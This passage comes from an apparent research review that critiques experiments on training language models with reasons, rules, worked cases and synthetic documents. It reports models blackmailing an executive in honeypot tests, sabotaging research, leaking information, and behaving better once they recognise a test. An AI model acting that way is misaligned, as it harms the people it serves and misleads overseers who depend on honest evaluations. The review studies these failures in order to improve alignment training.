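On Qwen2.5, the subrules removed 8 percentage points and the reasons removed 18. Both kinds of detail helped, but the reasons removed 10 points more than subrules of equal length. On Qwen3, the subrules removed 4 of the 6 points, so the reasons could improve on them by only 2. The Qwen2.5 result is good evidence that reasons can affect how a model interprets its rules, but the Qwen3 difference is too small to add much.

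A model can do harm without misusing policies in its reasoning, though. Kutasov and colleagues print an excerpt in which a model about to blackmail an executive argues from its assigned goal of serving American interests and cites no safety policy. A model trained on reasons might misuse policies less often partly because it mentions them less often. Harmful actions are a better guide to whether reasons help more than subrules, and Li and colleagues report that both additions helped on that measure.

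It is also unclear whether the three models trained on the same fine-tuning responses. Li and colleagues describe the data as "token-equivalent across specs", which would be unnecessary if they had used a single set of responses. The phrase suggests that they generated a separate set from each spec and then matched the sizes. In that case, the responses generated from the spec with reasons may have contained better arguments or shown different actions, so the documents may not account for all of the difference between the models. A crossed design would separate the effects of the documents and the responses. The experimenter would make three sets of documents and three sets of responses, then train a model on each of the nine combinations. If only the documents mattered, models trained on the same documents would behave alike regardless of which responses they trained on.

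Specs of equal length can still contain different amounts of information. The spec in Li and colleagues' main safety experiment explains how a fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending. These passages are closely relevant to an agent that is about to be replaced by another system. Someone who regards the added information as a confound would say they come close to coaching the model for the test, while someone who regards it as the mechanism would say they show a good explanation helping in a case that the short training conversations never included. The three-spec comparison has the same problem, and counting the test scenarios that each spec settles would help to resolve it.

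In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers added that the safety tests used models that were already instruction-tuned. The training data for such models includes a great deal about why blackmail is wrong, so even the arm given only a bare rule may draw on reasons learned earlier. This could make explanations look less useful than they would be for an unfamiliar value.

### Descriptions in place of worked cases

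The shipping world of Dispatch has rules that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Baines and colleagues used it to compare two kinds of detail. Their Charter documents contained both worked cases, with named crews and figures, and descriptions of the rules and the clerk's attitude to them. The researchers replaced worked cases with the same number of tokens of description.

The first version of the test covered two clauses, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals. Both appeared in the documents, but neither decided a case in the fine-tuning demonstrations, which this time always followed the Charter rather than choosing the cheapest crew. With the ordinary documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses 53 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a control trained on neutral text. In Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the rate from 26 to 37 per cent.

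Baines and colleagues then replaced the worked cases for these two clauses with descriptions. They write that the documents' benefit was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma. This could mean that GLM kept 73 per cent of its 34-point gain, which would put it at about 44 per cent, or that it lost 73 per cent, which would put it at about 28. The corresponding figures for Gemma are about 30 and 33 per cent. Gemma lost the larger share of its gain under the first reading, and GLM did under the second. Under either reading, the descriptions helped less than the mixture of descriptions and cases.

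The results were clearer in the Gemma 3 12B test mentioned earlier, in which the researchers removed the worked cases for every clause. The fine-tuning demonstrations were ambiguous, and the table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the Charter when the two motives conflicted.

| Midtraining, 50 million tokens | Before demonstrations | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Charter documents with worked cases | 38 | 65 |
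| Charter documents, description only | 38 | 37 |
| Neutral text | 7 | 22 |

The gain over neutral text, measured after the demonstrations, fell from 43 points to 15, but the two Charter models were level before the demonstrations. The worked cases made a difference only after the model had trained on demonstrations, perhaps because a case in a memo resembles a demonstration closely enough for the model to connect them. Each row comes from a single midtraining run, but the 28-point gap between the Charter models is much wider than the spread among neutral models of this size, so it is probably not due to chance.

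Removing worked cases from the Coin documents had almost no effect. Models trained on the documents chose the cheapest crew 81 per cent of the time with worked cases and 79 per cent without, compared with 69 per cent after neutral text. One sentence can state the Coin rule in full, but a model may need to see the Charter's procedure in use. If so, the value of a worked case depends on how hard the principle is to apply, and an experiment with a simple principle would tend to favour description. The Coin documents also produced a smaller gain, so there was less to lose when the cases were removed.

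Another result suggests that the models lacked ready access to the rules. Baines and colleagues tested Charter-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B with prompts that told them to follow the Charter by name, and the models' choices did not change appreciably. The models followed the Charter more often when the prompt listed its rules. The list would have made less difference if the models had merely been unwilling to follow the Charter.

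Two memos in the paper's appendix, both about the tie-break on deferrals, show what the replacement involved. The worked memo gives the records of four crews that are tied on runs and waiting time but have four, three, two and one deferrals, and corrects an operator who had used registry rank instead. The descriptive memo justifies the tie-break by explaining that deferrals reflect the difficulties a crew has recently absorbed, then describes how to file a correction. It still includes an example, in which a crew with three deferrals should come before a crew with one.

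In this pair, the text without the worked case still contained a reason. If the rest of the documents were similar, the result counts against the idea that a reason can replace a worked case of the same length. It provides little evidence about whether giving reasons is better than giving none, because the worked documents could contain reasons too, and some of the descriptive text was about filing. A sharper test would use three memos of equal length that share one plain statement of the rule, adding only a reason to the first, only a worked case to the second, and only office procedure to the third.

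### Documents about AIs that behave badly

Another control keeps the documents' subject the same but changes how the AIs in them behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, reports an experiment of this kind with a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs faced a choice and acted well, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs acted badly. A third copy skipped this stage. The documents took forms such as news features, film synopses and textbook chapters, and they explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training included.

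As expected, on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good conduct did best, the copy without documents came next, and the copy trained on bad conduct did worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which supplied the documents, and smaller still on questions from a safety textbook, which were less similar to the training text.

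The order did not hold in open conversation. OpenAI used seven tests, including compliance with its Model Spec, deception in real ChatGPT conversations and a blackmail scenario. The two copies with documents scored about the same on five of them. The copy whose documents showed good conduct behaved better in the blackmail scenario, while the one whose documents showed bad conduct did better on a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy without documents on every test. On agentic tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

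OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AIs improved conduct in conversation, but documents with the opposite examples helped about as much. Without the copy trained on bad conduct, OpenAI could easily have attributed the improvement to the good examples and the reasons for them. OpenAI suggests that both sets made AI alignment more salient to the model, which may then have learned good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail did rise during that training.

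This makes a comparison between training with and without the documents look like much weaker evidence about reasons. A control on an unrelated subject would not have revealed the problem, because it would have removed both the topic and the good conduct. But the experiment still lacks that control. The third copy received no extra text, so its lower scores in conversation could reflect 340 million fewer tokens of training rather than the missing subject. A complete version needs four arms: good conduct, bad conduct, unrelated text and no text.

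The result also concerns fiction and reportage in which other AIs make choices, so it may not apply to documents that set out the model's own principles at length. OpenAI lists text about a model's spec among the kinds of training text it has yet to try, and says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### The constitution as documents and as conversation

Kutasov and colleagues did train on documents about a model's own principles. In the comparison mentioned earlier, they compared constitution documents with conversations made from the same documents, which kept the information nearly constant while varying the format. The documents led to better recall than the conversations under several framings, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to do and what Claude prefers.

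Their explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge from pretraining text, so it readily absorbs facts in that form. A conversation in which the assistant states new facts about itself might teach those facts, but it might also teach that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

The documents also changed conduct. Training on more than 300 million tokens of them, including some fictional stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. Training on a large set that put more emphasis on stories of admirable AIs reduced it from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail test, so matching words alone is unlikely to explain these falls, and the models must have applied something from the documents to a quite different situation.

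It is harder to say which part of the documents helped. They described Claude's character, discussed the reasons behind it and showed AIs behaving well. The baseline, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, skipped the document stage and had no other text in its place. The 46-point fall is therefore the joint effect of reasons, rules, description, good examples and several hundred million tokens of training. Given OpenAI's result, a comparison with documents about a badly behaved AI would also be useful. The blackmail scenario was the only conversation test on which OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs gave the better result, so some of Anthropic's improvement might well remain in that comparison.

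The stories offer a good way to isolate the effect of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, to their other documents, and harmful behaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. The narration describes how a character thinks and feels as it sets a boundary or copes with criticism, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. An experimenter could test this by keeping each story's plot and actions but replacing the passages of inner thought with equally long descriptions of the room.

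Kutasov and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the models absorbed the content. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But the models were trained on different numbers of tokens, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens but with different recall would be more informative.

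The effect lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, another had the constitution documents first, and the other two had the documents followed by high-quality conversations about either avoiding harm or Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They report that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding harm and in behaving admirably.

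This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that little remained after reasoning training, but the two experiments used different rewards and documents. The amounts of text were similar, at over 300 million tokens for Anthropic's largest mixtures and 340 million for OpenAI's. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which gave the model no chance to practise that conduct. Anthropic's documents were also largely about Claude itself. Training the same model on each set of documents, and following each with both kinds of reinforcement learning, would show which difference matters. If the effects of the constitution documents lasted only when the rewards favoured harmlessness, the rewards would be part of the reason they lasted.

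## What makes a test scenario new?

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains the blackmail in the honeypot tests. The same kind of training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it failed when the model was an agent that could read email and act on it. A test written as a chat might have missed the problem. An experimenter who reports results on held-out scenarios therefore has to say how those scenarios differ from the training data.

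### Seven axes

If the training set includes a warehouse manager asking an assistant to change the date on a refrigeration check, a test scenario can differ from that request in at least seven ways.

| Axis | Close to the training example | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A freezer check | A reference for a former employee |
| Format | A chat message | A multiple-choice question, or a folder of emails |
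| Who faces the dilemma | The assistant | A user who wants advice |
| Tool use | The assistant can only write | The assistant can edit the log |
| Number of turns | One request | Twenty messages, with the request in the last |
| Pressure | A polite request | A threat to replace the assistant if it refuses |
| Stated answer | A training text gives the right action for this case | No training text gives it |

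If a test differs from the training data in several ways at once, a fall in the score is hard to interpret. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs, the gap between the two models was largest on multiple-choice questions, smaller in conversations and smallest on agentic tasks. OpenAI attributes this to growing distance from the training documents, but format, topic and tool use also changed. Whether training had stated the answer changed too, because the training articles were developed from the multiple-choice questions that showed the largest gap.

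Changing one axis at a time is more informative. Seven axes with two settings each give 128 combinations, but nine test sets are enough for a first look: one that matches the training data on every axis, seven that each change one axis, and one that changes them all.

Small changes to a test or to training can affect a model's behavior. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a research-sabotage test randomly chosen names, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often than when the AI was called Claude. A model trained on documents about Claude's principles might likewise apply them mainly when it is called Claude, so some tests should use another name or none. In another experiment, the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model improved faster on the honeypots even though the tools were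 not useful for the requests, but the changes to the system prompts may explain some of that effect.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pressure separately from ordinary good behaviour. They inserted into the conversation a response that violated the model's trained values, as if the model had given it, and then sent a generic follow-up. The score was the share of the model's originally good responses that stayed good under this pressure. An experimenter could use the same measure to test whether explanations help a model recover after such a response.

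Good results on new topics or under pressure do not by themselves show that explanations helped. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements that extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. Only a comparison between arms can show whether explanatory text produces broader or more persistent improvements.

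### New to the examples, familiar from the explanations

A scenario can be new to one arm and familiar to the other. Suppose every bare example concerns a log, but one explanation adds, "The same goes for references: an assistant should not praise work that nobody did." A test about a false reference is then new to the model trained on bare examples, but the answer is already in the other model's training data. If the second model does better, the reason may be that it was trained on that instruction.

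The experimenter therefore has to check, for each scenario, whether either arm's training text states the right action. A text states the action if it prescribes that action for the same situation or for one that differs only in names and setting. It only implies the action if a reader has to combine a reason with the facts of the case. For example, "never round a reading" states that the agent should not round down a warm temperature, whereas "People who were not here rely on this log" implies it. Scenarios are most useful for measuring the effect of reasons when neither arm's text states the right action but the explanation implies it.

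The two Charter clauses that Baines and colleagues held out of fine-tuning, the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals, meet only part of this condition. Models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly from the demonstrations, with or without the Charter documents, so only the held-out clauses could reveal a difference between the models. The documents raised the share of decisions that followed the held-out clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

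The neutral GLM model scored 19 per cent, about what it would get by choosing randomly among five crews, so a model could not easily guess these clauses from the others. The rise to 53 per cent is substantial, but the model is still wrong almost half the time. Gemma's gain of 11 points is less certain, because each figure comes from one training run and neutral Gemma models differed by up to 17 points on another Dispatch test. Baines and colleagues also studied an invented version of Python, where models followed the held-out rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

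The documents stated both clauses, so the clauses were new only in the sense that no demonstration had depended on them. The experiment measures whether a model can act on a rule it has read about but never practised, which is useful for developers who can write down a rule more easily than they can demonstrate it.

An experiment using Dispatch cannot show whether reasons help in cases that no rule covers, because Dispatch has no such cases. The Charter's criteria are exhaustive and select exactly one crew whenever any crew qualifies. A clerk who gave a run to a crew because it had just lost a ship would be making a mistake, even if the clerk was acting on the Charter's concern for fairness.

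Even the main Dispatch test may have been partly familiar. The ambiguous demonstrations contained no conflicts between the two motives, but Baines and colleagues did not exclude such conflicts from the worked cases in the documents, and they think the documents probably included some.

### Searching both corpora for leaks

Baines and colleagues took several precautions against copied text. They reserved 26 crew names and eight port names for the tests and discarded any document that used one. They wrote 100 templates for presenting a decision and kept ten out of fine-tuning, so the test prompts also looked different. They discarded documents that copied twelve consecutive words from the rules, or ten from the description of the clause the document was supposed to cover.

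They also removed near-duplicates, which they found by breaking each document into overlapping sequences of five characters. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. The cut-off was 0.72. Two documents with 1,000 different sequences each would reach it if they shared about 840. A later check, which covered about half of the documents, found no pairs above 0.85.

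Only the reserved names and templates separate the training text from the test. The limit on copied words stops documents from repeating the rules verbatim, and removing near-duplicates keeps them different from one another. A document could pass every check and still work through a test case with other names and slightly different numbers.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily reworded test items escape detection. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of programming problems, meaning items with the same content in different words. They then applied the methods that AI developers use to remove test items from training data. No single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates they had found. Together, the methods removed 11 per cent for one set of problems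 and under 1 per cent for the other.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the duplicates using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They retrieved the training items closest to each test problem and asked a language model whether each was a duplicate. Compared with human labels, the model wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate pairs, but it missed 30 per cent of one kind of partial match. A search like this therefore gives a lower bound on the number of leaks.

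Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by a similar amount on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training set. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but this is a weak test because Olmo scored close to chance there. Training on the most similar non-duplicate items barely helped. They call the result shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related tasks.

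The test should include whole families of scenarios that are missing from training, preferably from a different writer. Holding out 200 of 1,000 generated scenarios at random isn't enough, because both arms could learn the habits of the model that wrote them, such as always putting the temptation in the last email.

1. Collect everything that each arm trains on, including documents, system prompts and explanations.
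2. For each test scenario, retrieve the 100 closest texts from each corpus.
3. Ask a judge whether any of them states the right action for that scenario, and have people check a sample from each corpus.
4. Plant some reworded test scenarios in a copy of each corpus to see how many the search misses.
5. If either corpus states the answer, remove the scenario from the main test for both arms.

Deleting the text that contains the answers from the corpus, rather than removing the scenarios from the test, would change what one arm learns. Results on the removed scenarios are still worth reporting separately. If the explained arm leads by 20 points on scenarios whose answers were in its training text and by 2 points on the others, most of its advantage comes from recall.

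### Training on advice and testing on action

The dataset that Kutasov and colleagues found most efficient, called difficult advice, differs from the honeypots in several ways. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant responds with careful advice that fits Claude's constitution. Supervised fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered harmful behaviour on the honeypots to about 1 per cent. Training on synthetic honeypots took 85 million tokens to reach the same level, even with the reflective responses that had earlier cut the rate from 22 to 3 per cent.

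In the printed example, a security architect for a power grid asks Claude how much of the network an automated defence system should be allowed to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10 per cent, and attacks now move faster than analysts can respond. Claude declines to name a number. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures on its own and requiring human approval for disruptive ones, and it leaves the decision to the company's staff and possibly its regulators.

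This dataset is far from a blackmail test in format, tool use and who faces the dilemma, but much closer in topic, since both concern what an automated system may do without human permission. The similarity was partly deliberate. To create the dataset, the team gave Claude a summary of the behaviour they feared, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. Claude then developed scenarios to test those principles. The result shows that a value can carry over from advice to action, but the developers chose that value with the problem in mind. A team that had never seen the honeypots might have written less useful conversations.

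Most of the improvement depended on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each response under a system prompt that included part of the constitution, and a new instance of Claude then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent, barely below the original 22. Omitting a separate step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. The unfamiliar setting therefore can't account for the improvement, since nearly the same questions with weaker answers barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It is unclear what the rewriting added, because the drafts probably already contained some ethical reasoning, and the rewriting could have changed both the advice and the reasons for it.

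Kutasov and colleagues also tested these models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures. Training on synthetic honeypots nearly eliminated harmful behaviour on the honeypot tests but produced no comparable improvement on this broader assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, however.

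This pattern resembles shallow generalisation, and it complicates the case for explanations. The responses in the larger honeypot dataset included ethical reasoning, but that was not enough to produce a broad improvement. The choice of situations seems to have mattered too. An experiment that gave one arm reasons with varied situations and the other arm bare actions with near-copies of the test could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the situations.

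### Why similar wording is a poor measure of distance

An experimenter might try to measure newness by comparing the wording of the trained value with that of the tested value. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, using either preference tuning or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested each copy on the other values in 11,188 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions that different values favoured.

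Let a be the base model's score on value w, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on value v. The measure of transfer is

G(v, w) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model acts on fairness in 60 per cent of the relevant scenarios, and training on honesty raises this to 80 per cent. Then G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap.

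Liu and colleagues compared these results with several measures of similarity computable before training. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with transfer. The best measures used the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One was the average activations for responses that supported a value minus the average for responses that opposed it. Measures of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for a symmetrical measure was about 0.89.

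How alike two values sound may therefore be a poor guide to how close they are in what a model learns. Liu and colleagues had removed duplicates from their list of values, so the 0.05 is little evidence about near-synonyms, and embeddings remain useful for finding reworded copies of a test. They also compared descriptions of values, not whole scenarios. When they applied a text embedding to examples of behaviour instead, its predictions improved considerably, though activations still predicted better.

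An experimenter with access to a model's activations could use them to choose test values at several distances from the trained value, then check whether the advantage of explanations grows or shrinks with distance. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, though, so the experimenter can use this distance to help choose tests but not to prove that any particular test is new.

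### Invented words and published tests

A model may also have learned the answer in pretraining, before either kind of value training begins. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using invented words. One training statement was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Models that weren't trained on these statements scored close to chance, which is good evidence that they didn't already know the answers.

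Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. They tested the model on reworded training facts, reversed facts, conclusions that required combining two facts, and categories for which the training text stated only the larger group they belonged to. Questions of this last kind remained difficult under every method they tried.

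A value experiment could copy this progression. Suppose the training documents explain that clerks never alter a "morvel" because absent traders rely on it, and mention elsewhere that a "drenn" is a kind of morvel. An easy test rewords the request to alter a morvel. A harder test asks the model to alter a drenn, which the documents mention only as a kind of morvel. The model has to combine that fact with the explanation to know that it should refuse.

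Invented words hide the facts of a scenario, but a model's existing preferences still affect its choices. A model that already favours honest records will tend to avoid altering a morvel once the term is explained. Baines and colleagues recognise that their models had existing attitudes to fairness and profit, even in a fictional shipping world, so they adjusted the prices until a neutral model chose the two options about equally often. They recommend checking a model's prior tendencies in any new setting. Their first version of the Charter also left some choices undecided. Models chose the cheapest crew in those cases, which mixed up the two motives the experiment was supposed to separate.

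Published tests become familiar over time. Anthropic had pretrained the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, but later models' training data may include the scenario and years of commentary on it. If both arms start from the same pretrained model, they have had the same exposure to this material, so it does not automatically favour either. The exposure can still leave less room for improvement. It might also help the explained arm more, if documents about AI ethics make the model more likely to draw on earlier training data about the test.

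### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave well because it realises it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

In the arm trained on explanations, documents about oversight, deception and AI safety might teach the model what safety tests look like, so that it behaves better in tests but no better elsewhere. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own documents and recommends that future studies control for it. Examples can have the same effect if they resemble the test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots may make a model more aware of evaluations,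 especially if the same process generated the training scenarios and the tests.

The style of a prompt can be enough to raise the probability that a model assigns to being in an evaluation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that text in the style of AI researchers raised this probability by 13 to 27 per cent, even when the system prompt stated that the models were talking to real users.

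It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and other work that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an earlier study of 25 models found only five whose compliance with requests differed by more than 1 per cent when they thought they were being observed.

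An explicit cue can have a larger effect. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 models switched from giving most weight to a military operation's chance of success to giving most weight to civilian victims when told that researchers were testing alignment. Both findings can be true because a model's spontaneous remark about a test need not influence its decision, whereas a prompt that mentions alignment also reveals which considerations the tester cares about.

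An experimenter can check for this by writing each scenario twice. One version of the refrigeration case would look like a typical honeypot, with a grand goal in the system prompt and an email pointing out that nobody checks the log. The other would offer the same temptation among ordinary work messages, with irrelevant attachments and the occasional typo. Suppose the explained arm behaves well in 88 per cent of the obvious tests and 76 per cent of the realistic ones, while the bare arm scores 70 and 74. The explained arm's advantage falls from 18 points to 2, so most of that advantage depended on the scenario looking like a test. Asking both models afterwards whether the situation was real would help confirm this, although a model may recognise a test without reporting it.

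### Tuning to one test, and scores near zero

A test scenario becomes less new each time researchers use its results to improve the training data. The model never sees the scenario, but the researchers keep whatever changes raise the model's score on it. Kutasov and colleagues regard trying many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work. That is probably true for a developer, but the practice introduces a bias into an experiment.

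Suppose a team makes 20 datasets that all lead to a true harmful behaviour rate of 10 per cent, and chance variation in each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate, so the best dataset will appear to have a rate of about 6.3 per cent. If the team tested that dataset again on fresh scenarios, the measured rate would return to about 10 per cent.

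The bias is worse when one arm gets more tuning than the other. Kutasov and colleagues list eight paragraphs that they injected into the system prompt to improve the honeypot responses, but they describe only two ways of filtering the plain ones. In a fair comparison, each arm gets the same number of attempts. The team should tune both arms on a development set and run the final test only after finalizing the datasets, preferably with scenarios from someone who has seen neither dataset.

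Once every model does well on a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0 per cent on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee safety in other situations. Even in the same kind of scenario, a model that scores zero may still sometimes behave harmfully. If a model does no harm in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n, so a model with 300 clean trials could still have a true rate of about 1 per cent.

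Comparing arms takes many more trials when rates are this low. An experimenter needs about 175 trials per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 22 to 11 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, also a halving, takes about 4,700. These figures assume independent trials, and running one scenario a hundred times gives much less information than running a hundred scenarios once each. Liu and colleagues' transfer measure does not solve the problem, because when a model already scores 98 per cent, a one-point gain counts as closing half the remaining gap, even if it is only noise.

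The remedy is to use harder scenarios, but choosing them can introduce a new bias. If the experimenter keeps the scenarios that the bare arm failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The explained arm, which was not part of this selection, will then look better even if the two models are equally good. The experimenter should instead use a third model, trained separately from both arms, to determine which scenarios are hard enough.

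## How can applying a value be told apart from a change in general ability?

Harder scenarios also demand more skill, and a model that lacks the skill can look well behaved. For example, an agent that cannot open the refrigeration log cannot falsify it. Greater ability can also raise a score, since a model that reads its emails more carefully may notice that a false time would mislead the auditor, and so do better on an honesty test without giving honesty any more weight. Training on explanations could have either effect. Long written reasons give a model practice in reading and argument, but they usually contain no tool calls, so the model may get worse at using tools.

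### Harmless for lack of skill

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use when an agent's next action could do harm. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which does no harm but is not evidence of good judgement. The table gives percentages for four of the eight agents.

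| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Safe share of useful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

A test that counted only harm would give AutoGLM a score of 90.5 per cent, slightly better than Gemini's 89.6, although AutoGLM took the safe action less than a third as often. Across the eight agents, the share of useful actions correlates at 0.91 with success on ordinary phone tasks, and agents failed to act more often when Tang and colleagues removed the visual input. Failure to act therefore appears to reflect a lack of skill. But skill did not determine which action an agent chose. Kimi 2.5 did slightly worse than MobileAgent 3.5 on ordinary tasks but took the safe action more than twice as often.

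### When better reading raises the score

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over the safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which many safety benchmarks correlated so closely with capability that a gain in capability could be mistaken for a gain in safety.

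Models with greater general ability do not always do better on tests of values. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, although this shrank to −0.16 in a larger set of 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found general capability largely unrelated to a model's propensity for unsafe actions. There is therefore no standard correction for ability, and experimenters have to measure how their training changed the skills their test requires.

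### Training traits into Gemini 3 Flash

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran into the opposite problem, a loss of skill, when they trained Gemini 3 Flash to have a short list of traits (*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, 2026). They midtrained it on generated blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads describing a world in which Gemini has these traits. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer users' requests with the relevant trait in its system prompt, then refine each answer in a separate conversation. They removed the system prompt before training.

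The fine-tuning data consisted of single requests for difficult advice. The team chose four tests that differed from it in at least one respect.

| Test | What happens | Main differences from training |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | The model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with escalating delusions | Many turns, sustained pressure |
| Constraint violation | An agent can break a rule to meet a performance target | Tools, pressure to perform |
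| Agentic misalignment | An email agent faces a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy, and can leak information | Tools, many turns |
| Auditing agent | Another model has five turns to make Gemini violate a given trait, and changes its approach as it goes | Several turns, adaptive pressure |

Fine-tuning improved the results on all four, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Midtraining improved most of them, and its benefit often added to that of fine-tuning. The team checked for lost ability by comparing the models' answers side by side with a baseline model's and by running SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering. Both measures stayed mostly flat.

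In earlier versions, the synthetic data contained no tool calls, and training on it sometimes made the model worse at using tools. In the constraint-violation test, a model that can't use a tool might invent a reason for not using it, which would look like a principled refusal. Midtraining also caused severe losses of ability for many weeks. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped, and the team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint did too, because midtraining could not then erase chat and tool skills learned in fine-tuning.

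The flat SWE-Bench score makes it less likely that the final improvements came from broken tool use. But the experiment does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of examples, because the team planned every midtraining document around a trait, an action that displayed it and a reason why the action displayed it, and trained no version without the reasons. The most successful list of traits also came with explanations of how to trade one trait off against another, but the team did not test the effect of those explanations separately.

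### Habits that resemble values

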